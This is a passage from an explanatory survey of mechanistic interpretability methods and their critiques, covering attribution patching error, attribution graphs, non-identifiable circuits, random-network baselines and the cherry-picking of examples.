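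Attention heads have similar flat regions. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change to its query barely affects its attention, though a large change could shift that attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found many activations in a 12-billion-parameter model that mattered under real patching but had low gradient-based scores, especially among the queries and keys that determine where heads attend. To address this, they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for what comes after.

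They also found that opposing effects can hide a component. Suppose a head raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the second effect is 5% too large, the estimated net effect is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. To catch such cases, they repeated the calculation with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the results.

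### Averaging gradients along the path

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a more general remedy for flat regions. Instead of using the gradient at the starting point, the researcher averages it over the whole path from $a$ to $a'$:

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\,dt.$$

For one activation, multiplying the average gradient by the change in the activation gives the exact effect. In the example, the gradient is 0 as $a$ moves from 2 to 1, then 1 as $a$ moves from 1 to 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives −1, the true effect. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, which leaves some error, and each additional point requires more computation.

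Circuit researchers first applied the single-gradient estimate to *edges*, the connections between components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored every edge, removed the least important, and recovered circuits better than existing automated methods that used real patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) added integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. On many tasks, its circuits were more faithful than those from a single gradient, although real patching sometimes produced more faithful circuits than either.

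EAP-IG is still used, for example in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which is about editing what language models know. The paper chose it because scores based on a single gradient can yield broken circuits that lack key intermediate steps. But to save time, EAP-IG moves all the activations along the path together, so its score for one component may differ from the effect of patching that component alone.

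### How close the estimates come to real patching

In Nanda's tests on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. It worked badly for the first MLP layer and for the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. Replacing the whole list is a big change, and attribution patching uses a straight-line estimate, which works best for small changes.

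Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. For attribution patching, it ran from 7% to 69%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
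|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names, as in the Mary sentence | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 | Choosing a larger number | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The names task used a matched pair of prompts, whereas the other two tasks replaced a word with a random one. The larger errors on those two tasks may therefore come from the crude replacement as much as from the tasks themselves.

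The errors matter most when deciding which heads belong in a circuit. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the names task in GPT-2. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. That head ranked seventh under real patching but 27th by attribution score, because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

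Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch rather than to the patched component. They corrected for it by adding a term for how fast the gradient itself changes:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \delta\cdot\nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives. This moved the missed head up to 12th place and recovered all 20 heads. It does not always help, though. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. Nor would a single correction help with $\min(a, 1)$, since the gradient at 2 is zero and isn't changing. Five steps would give −0.8, much nearer the true −1.

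With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the true effect, but in Pythia-410M the error was about 18.5% with 35 points, slightly worse than with ten. This suggests the gradient calculation and the real patch did not measure exactly the same change, so some of the reported error may not come from the straight-line estimate.

Zhang and Wang also divided the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. The score is therefore useful for choosing which estimates to recheck, but it isn't reliable enough to decide which ones to believe.

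### Whether mechanistic researchers repeated the failures of saliency

Critics from explainable AI argue that MI researchers named their field to set it apart from older explanation methods and their weaknesses, then repeated those weaknesses. The random-weight results support part of this argument. Méloux and colleagues list studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers, and others in which circuit searches and causal abstraction methods produced explanations of random networks. Adebayo's group had found much the same failures in saliency maps.

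The charge also partly applies to attribution patching. Saliency researchers knew that gradients vanish in flat regions and had published integrated gradients as a remedy years before Nanda proposed using a single gradient. He called integrated gradients his favourite method of its kind. But he recommended attribution patching for generating hypotheses, which would then be tested with real patching or a stricter method, and he warned that missed components would be a worse problem than false alarms.

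The best reply is that an attribution-patching score estimates an effect researchers can measure, by patching a high-scoring head and seeing whether the output changes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody generally knows the correct saliency map for a photograph. Deleting the highlighted pixels is a partial check, but it creates an image unlike those the network was trained on. The difference is one of degree, since researchers can also delete or swap words in a text, and patching an activation can also put the network in an unusual state.

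This reply applies only to results that someone has checked. Patching the 20 highest-scoring heads exposes false positives but would miss an important head that ranked 27th. Kramár and colleagues addressed this by patching random groups of the low-scoring components together. If many such groups have little effect, a large missed effect is unlikely, and they showed how to bound its probability. A paper that reports only gradient scores has done neither check, so its evidence is open to the same objection as a saliency map.

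### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at its answer to one prompt. They replaced the model's MLPs with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few learned features. They also froze each head's attention at its values from the original run. This makes the head linear, as Nanda had noted when he suggested combining frozen attention with attribution patching.

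The researchers also freeze the remaining non-linear steps, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Gradient times activation is then exact within the simplified model, and they use it to draw the graph's edges. They add error nodes for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

An exact edge in the simplified model is still only a hypothesis about the original, because the transcoder may reach the same output as the MLPs in a different way. Without the error nodes, Anthropic's largest transcoder version of a small model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph also doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another, because attention is frozen.

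To test these hypotheses, the researchers suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. One model, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, answered "Austin", and its graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step on that prompt, but weaker evidence for the individual edges, because the researchers changed a whole group of features and many different graphs would predict the same answer.

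Researchers have continued to use attribution to learned features in 2026, including in an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. Zhang and Wang warn that a sparse autoencoder's non-linear step can add further error to gradient estimates, but they leave measuring this effect to future work. Barez and colleagues treat discovering circuits with replacement models and verifying them causally as separate topics, though an attribution graph requires both.

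## Whether passing a test identifies the mechanism

Many different attribution graphs would have passed the test with the Texas and California features, so passing it can't show which graph is right. Every method covered so far has this problem to some degree.

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different values of its parameters always produce different data, so that enough data would settle the values:

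$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of data they produce. For example, if someone can measure only the sum of two numbers, no amount of data will show whether they are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues extend the idea to explanations of networks. They describe an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the set of candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

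Patching can meet this standard for some claims. The effect of patching one head on given prompts is identifiable, because the researcher controls the whole experiment and can measure the effect. But whether the mechanism is located in that head is not identifiable from this experiment, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. An *identification assumption* is a condition that would make the location identifiable, such as that no other part can produce the behaviour.

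### A network that computes "A or B"

Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever part A or part B is active, and both are active on every test prompt. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's answers perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary part. Removing either A or B alone from the network doesn't change its answers, so a researcher who removes one part at a time might conclude that neither matters.

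Removing both parts would expose the mistake, and so would the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to the Mary circuit. When A is removed, the A-only circuit stops answering "yes", but the full network still answers "yes" through B. Only a circuit with both parts matches the network after every possible removal. Prompts that activate just one part would also help.

A stronger test can therefore identify the circuit in this example, but nobody can try every combination of removals in a large network. The Mary circuit includes backup heads of this kind, and it did badly when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst combination.

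### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group as *The Dead Salmons*, tried to count the rival explanations. It used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A programmer could write XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These programs give the same answers by different steps.

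The researchers first ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but many readings were possible. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. This neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for counting it as "on" is 0.25, but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.75. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000.

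Next they started from the algorithm, as Geiger's group does, and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched it. They tried two algorithms and accepted only perfect scores. Both algorithms passed, matching the network in a total of 159 different ways. A perfect score on one of the field's strictest causal tests therefore did not establish which algorithm the network ran or where in the network it ran.

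Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, so training a network on more tasks may leave fewer competing explanations.

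The count of 85 circuits probably exaggerates the problem. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give the right answers, so a circuit with a useless extra connection would pass. Some of the 85 may therefore be near-copies, and tests for completeness and minimality might have rejected many of them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers had already excluded any match contained in a broader one.

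XOR also has only four possible inputs (plus some noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why. That is reasonable, though we can't infer from counts in toy networks how many rivals a circuit in a language model has.

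### Circuits that change with the data or the settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether a search finds the same circuit twice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for EAP-IG and related gradient-based searches. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, on three tasks, including the Mary task. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one, so identical circuits score 1.

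When run on each of 100 random resamples of the prompts, the search found circuits whose overlap averaged 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave an average overlap of 0.80.

Changing the search settings could matter much more. In one task, the model has to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. For one of the Llama models, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they were about equally faithful, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. This is a real language model in a situation close to "A or B", although neither circuit passes its test perfectly.

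The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the Mary task in the same model. This result is less informative because the circuits' outputs differed from the model's on around 70% of prompts, so the circuits were not serious competing explanations of its behavior.

Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. Some of the instability may come from using too few prompts or from errors in the gradient estimates, and some comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often around half the average effect. More prompts would give a steadier average, but they wouldn't help a researcher choose between two parts that do the same job.

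### Useful subnetworks in untrained networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed that a search can turn a random network into an accurate image classifier just by deleting connections. They kept the network's random weights fixed and gave each connection a score. They then used only the 30% of connections with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores to improve accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The surviving subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of the test images correctly, the same accuracy that ResNet-34, a smaller standard network, reaches after ordinary training.

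Circuit researchers also discard most of a network and check what the rest can do. The full random network could not classify images at all, even though a subnetwork of it could. Finding a subnetwork that does a task therefore doesn't show that the full network does the task in the same way, or that it does the task at all.

But choosing the connections was itself a kind of training, because Ramanujan and colleagues used labelled images to select from a vast number of subnetworks. Most circuit researchers start with a model that can already do the task and test whether the circuit behaves like the full model. The image subnetwork would fail that test. Wang and colleagues also chose from only 144 heads, by measuring their effects. The warning applies more strongly to automated searches that pick from millions of small parts and score the result by its accuracy.

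### Patching a direction the network may not use

More precise patching can also create more rivals. Instead of replacing a whole activation, researchers often change it along one direction and leave the rest alone. If $a$ is the current activation, $a'$ is the activation from another prompt and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v.$$

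*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from Geiger's group, finds $v$ by training it to have the desired effect on the model's output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

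The third unit alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same output as input 5 gives, although the patch doesn't change the third unit. The patch activates the second unit, which is normally dormant, based on the difference between the runs in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output.

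They found something similar in GPT-2 small. On the Mary task, they used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They searched an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each patch lowered the logit difference. A drop of more than 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name the higher logit.

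| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP layer carried the order of the names, patching the whole layer should also have hurt the right answer, but it helped slightly. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

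They also showed that editing a fact with ROME has nearly the same effect as intervening on a single direction. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that in the three-unit network, the correct direction also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. That direction, the third unit's, has a disconnected part too, because a change in that unit can cancel a change in the second. Once that part is removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

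They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they would have concluded from this that DAS had found nothing in the MLP. The experiment on facts fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it did not show whether the direction would work on new pairs.

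Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the first point. They noted that rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network turns the misleading direction into the faithful one, so the distinction between them is artificial. On the second point, they had argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, so a single component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

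Patching the whole layer avoids most of this dispute, because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits up a direction. The layer might hold two signals that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and agreed with them that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the names' order. Other researchers can apply this by patching the whole component as well as the direction, and being suspicious if only the direction works.

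### Random networks and the dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues compare convincing explanations of networks with random weights, a problem in interpretability, to a 2009 neuroscience result. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests.

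Earlier work had shown that saliency maps and probes can give similar results for trained and random models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models of many sizes. They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the models' activations. They also used automatic scoring, in which a language model describes a feature and researchers check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, autoencoders for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones.

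Circuits and causal abstraction are vulnerable too. *The Dead Salmons* cites the group's own toy networks, where random weights also allowed several incompatible explanations. It also cites a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

The paper's own demonstration used the random BERT and the 300 film-review sentences described earlier. Besides a trained probe, it included an analysis of the main directions along which the activations varied, and several of these correlated with whether a review was positive.

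The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the dead fish was not processing the photographs, whereas the random BERT did receive the reviews. Any response in the fish had to be a false discovery, but BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, and the only false conclusion would be that BERT had learned to represent it. Similarly, a feature that is active only on the word "dog" is easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues undermine the inference that a high-scoring feature is one the model learned and uses.

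The problem is more serious for causal abstraction, because the claim is about the algorithm the network runs. A random network that can't do a task isn't running an algorithm for it. But a very complicated mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables can produce a false match by doing the computation itself, much as a flexible probe can learn a task on its own.

To turn their comparison with random networks into a statistical test, Méloux and colleagues repeat the analysis on $B$ random copies. If $k$ copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

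$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}.$$

One test compared probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 20 random copies of it. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only at the middle layers.

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if just one copy does as well as the trained model. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. No layer could have passed at the usual 0.05 threshold after a standard correction for testing several layers, which is the kind of correction the original salmon study argued for. Using a few hundred random copies would fix both problems.

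### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the general objection as "Validation is not identification." A test shows what changed when a researcher intervened. It takes further assumptions to show that the change points to one mechanism and rules out others. They list common results and the assumptions that each leaves open:

| Method | Typical result | What it leaves open |
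|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | Whether the effect went through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes behaviour | Whether the features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | The network matches the algorithm under intervention | Whether the search found a real match or an accidental one |
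| Probing with ablation | Removing a property has no effect | Whether the network also represents it elsewhere |

They want interpretability papers that make causal claims to follow the practice in econometrics, where a researcher who says that a policy caused an outcome is expected to state what must be true for the data to show it.

One of Lin and Liu's examples is a 2025 study of sparse autoencoders by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Lin and Liu infer that the features are not the model's true units. The finding is evidence against treating any one set of features as final, but it doesn't show that the features are arbitrary, since the larger set may be more complete.

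Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers to find out whether they state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. By their coding, no paper contained a proper test that could have falsified its claim, and only three had a partial one. Five papers used a validation result as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so in part. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

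Their second audit used two coders and again found no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers it covered. It found that 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts don't have a section on assumptions, so zero out of 30 was the only possible result, yet Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding. The coders also agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of papers, which is little better than chance given how often they used each label.

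The descriptions of individual papers are not always accurate either:

- **Wang and colleagues:** the audit records no test that could have falsified the Mary circuit. In fact, they searched for removals that would break it and predicted which sentences would make the model fail. Lin and Liu also say that they never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but they reported backup heads and tested for completeness.
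- **Makelov and colleagues:** according to Lin and Liu, they assumed that the patched direction was the only cause of the effect. They tested this by removing part of the direction and by patching the whole layer.
- **Jing Huang and colleagues:** Lin and Liu say that this 2023 paper assumed single neurons were the right units to study. Wu and colleagues, who include Huang, describe it as a test of another team's explanations of neurons. It found that a neuron can correlate strongly with a concept and have little or no effect on how the model uses it.

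These errors weaken the claim that researchers leave their assumptions untested. Wang and colleagues had no section with the right title, but they tested their circuit more than many papers that might include one. As Lin and Liu point out, the argument doesn't depend on the counts. The experiments on small networks and patched directions support it better than the audits do.

### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

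A pragmatist can reply that an explanation needs to predict what the network will do and help people control it, but doesn't have to be unique. *The Dead Salmons* takes this view and holds that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that the reply from Geiger's group also defended DAS partly on these grounds. Lin and Liu would exempt researchers who take this position, provided they drop causal language.

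The reply works well for uses that someone has tested, but less well for new ones, because rival explanations whose predictions matched on every past test can give different predictions on a new one. In the "A or B" network, the A-only circuit predicts every answer on ordinary prompts. But if an engineer trusts it and deletes A to remove the behaviour, the behaviour will continue through B.

A pragmatist therefore has to give up claiming that the network works only by these steps, or that one part is solely responsible for a behaviour. The most serious loss for AI safety is the claim that a model can't do something because researchers have removed the circuit for it or never found one. To support that claim, researchers would have to rule out other routes to the same behaviour.

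Researchers can still report what all the surviving explanations have in common. Méloux and colleagues see promise in causal abstraction because a coarser description can treat redundant parts as one unit. In the example network, that unit would be "A or B", and an engineer who wanted to remove the behaviour would know to delete both A and B.

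## Reliance on selected examples

Researchers usually choose the cases on which they test an explanation, and that choice partly determines whether the explanation passes. In 2023, Stephen Casper criticized MI papers for basing their arguments on selected neurons, circuits and tasks without saying how the researchers had selected them. He objected to papers that move from one flattering example to the next, with no systematic evaluation and no correction for how many possibilities the researchers had searched. He accepted opening a paper with such an example and admitted doing it himself.

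A network has so many neurons and connections that anyone who searches for long enough will find some that fit an appealing explanation. Casper also worried that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will develop methods that do well in the best case. Someone checking an AI system for dangerous behaviour has to deal with whatever case comes up.

### What one example can establish

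Suppose a paper presents a neuron that responds to pictures of cats. The researchers might be claiming that such neurons exist, that they are common, or that "cats" fully describes what this neuron does.

One case can establish that such neurons exist, however the researchers found it, provided they test it well enough to rule out a coincidence.

It can't establish that they are common. If a method gives a clear result for only 5% of neurons and a researcher tries 50, the chance of at least one clear result is

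$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

When researchers choose which neurons to show, a paper is almost as likely to include one that the method explains well if the method usually fails as if it usually works. To judge how often the method works, readers need results from a random sample of neurons, or at least the number of neurons the researchers tried.

One case also cannot show that a description is complete, and more cases of the same kind add little. Researchers have to look for inputs on which the description could fail, and a single failure is enough to refute it.

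### Images made to excite a neuron

Casper's leading example was *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues about images that strongly activate part of a network. To make one, a computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the activation of a chosen neuron or channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places). This mostly produces fine-grained noise unless researchers add constraints that favour more natural images. Casper compared the article's cover images with some from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images. The Microscope images were much harder to make out and, in his experience, typical.

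This comparison is weak evidence of selection. Casper judged the images by eye, and his images came from a deep layer of a different network. Olah and colleagues had also labelled one set in the article as hand-picked and published images for every channel in an appendix, so readers could check the selection.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well synthetic images and ordinary photographs help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by Olah's method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the channel. They also answered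 faster and more confidently with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%.

Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that Olah's team had chosen as easy to interpret with channels picked at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that selection was a minor problem here. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the charge that the published images were unrepresentative. The researchers were often surprised that participants chose correctly, so an image that looks obscure can still be informative. The study is stronger evidence against the method itself, which performed worse than a simpler one.

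Casper drew the same conclusion. Olah and colleagues had used photographs to check their reading of a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and Casper asked why they didn't just use photographs in the first place. A commenter replied that the article had answered this. If every photograph that excites a neuron shows both snow and skiers, researchers can't tell from the photographs which of the two matters, but a synthetic image might contain only one.

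In a similar example from the article, a synthetic image suggested that one neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several different images for the neuron, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, which pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Casper accepted that synthetic images can add to what photographs show, but thought that testing them on a task would have made a much stronger case.

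Borowski's experiment could not have detected this advantage. When snow and skiers always appear together, a participant can pick the right photograph by looking for either. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. That reply is fair if the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour, but less so if the aim is to predict how the network will react to snow without skiers.

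### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

Random selection of neurons doesn't solve the problem if the data are too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. In a dataset of questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people handling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a convincing but wrong explanation.

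To find out how common this was, they tested randomly chosen neurons and random directions, which combine many neurons. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
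| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, the two annotators saw a pattern in about a third of the control sets, which were random sentences with no pattern by design. Someone who reads top examples without such a control should therefore expect many false discoveries. Patterns were far more frequent for neurons, so chance doesn't explain those results. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

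Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and have something else in common.

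They did find some wider regularities. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs they checked showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. For 7.4% of pairs, a steady trend appeared in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their own main results cover one activation per sentence in one layer of one model, and they examined two earlier layers only informally.

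### The indirect-object circuit outside its templates

Casper complained that the papers he criticised gave no details of how their tasks were chosen. That is not quite true of the Mary circuit paper, in which Wang and colleagues said they chose the task because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". But this reason supports Casper's underlying point, since they picked a behaviour they already expected to be able to explain.

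The algorithm they described discards any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried it on a different kind of prompt, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The prompt ends "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each occur twice, so the algorithm outputs "Alice", while GPT-2 small correctly outputs "Charlie".

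One sentence is enough to refute the claim that this algorithm explains how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit on the 15 templates they studied, and they had described the task's restricted form. It also doesn't show that the model has a more general ability, because the model could have predicted "Charlie" for a shallow reason, such as how often or how recently the name had appeared.

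Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit more systematically. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence, so that both names occurred twice and the algorithm had no name left to output. In another version, they mentioned Mary three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind and compared the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit:

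| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still favoured the right name, by odds of about 8 to 1 when Mary occurred twice. Wang and colleagues had counted a similar experiment as a success because the model made more mistakes when both names were repeated, as they had predicted. But the model was still right about three times in four, even though the algorithm, as written, gives no answer in such cases.

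The circuit did even better than the model, but for a reason that has little to do with how the model works. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John". In the new sentences, "Mary" is repeated too, but the replacement hides this, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and answers correctly. The original prompts could not have exposed this problem, because they repeat only one name.

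When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with some extra connections from the input, and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Although the list of heads generalises, the description of what those heads do is incomplete.

Even when two prompts use the same heads, those heads may do different things. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. The circuits fell into clusters, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. A prompt's cluster depended strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small, but more on details of the wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Averaging over templates can therefore combine several mechanisms into a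 circuit that no single prompt uses in full.

### Easy tasks

Casper had the same worry about other well-known studies, including those on curve detectors in image networks, on induction heads, and on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition (the kind of arithmetic used for clock times). Unlike the tasks in these studies, the problems people use neural networks for are ones they can't program by hand, so he doubted that success on easy tasks is strong evidence of success on hard ones. He also suspected that researchers might have tried several tasks and published the ones that worked.

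He offered no evidence that anyone had done this. He conceded that all the papers made fairly compelling cases for their explanations, and that the work on curve detectors and modular addition left little room for doubt. He praised the knockout tests of Wang and colleagues. He also wanted exploratory research and toy problems to continue, but with a smaller share of the effort. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he called for a mix of basic science and engineering, and said that most interpretability research in AI safety was then basic science.

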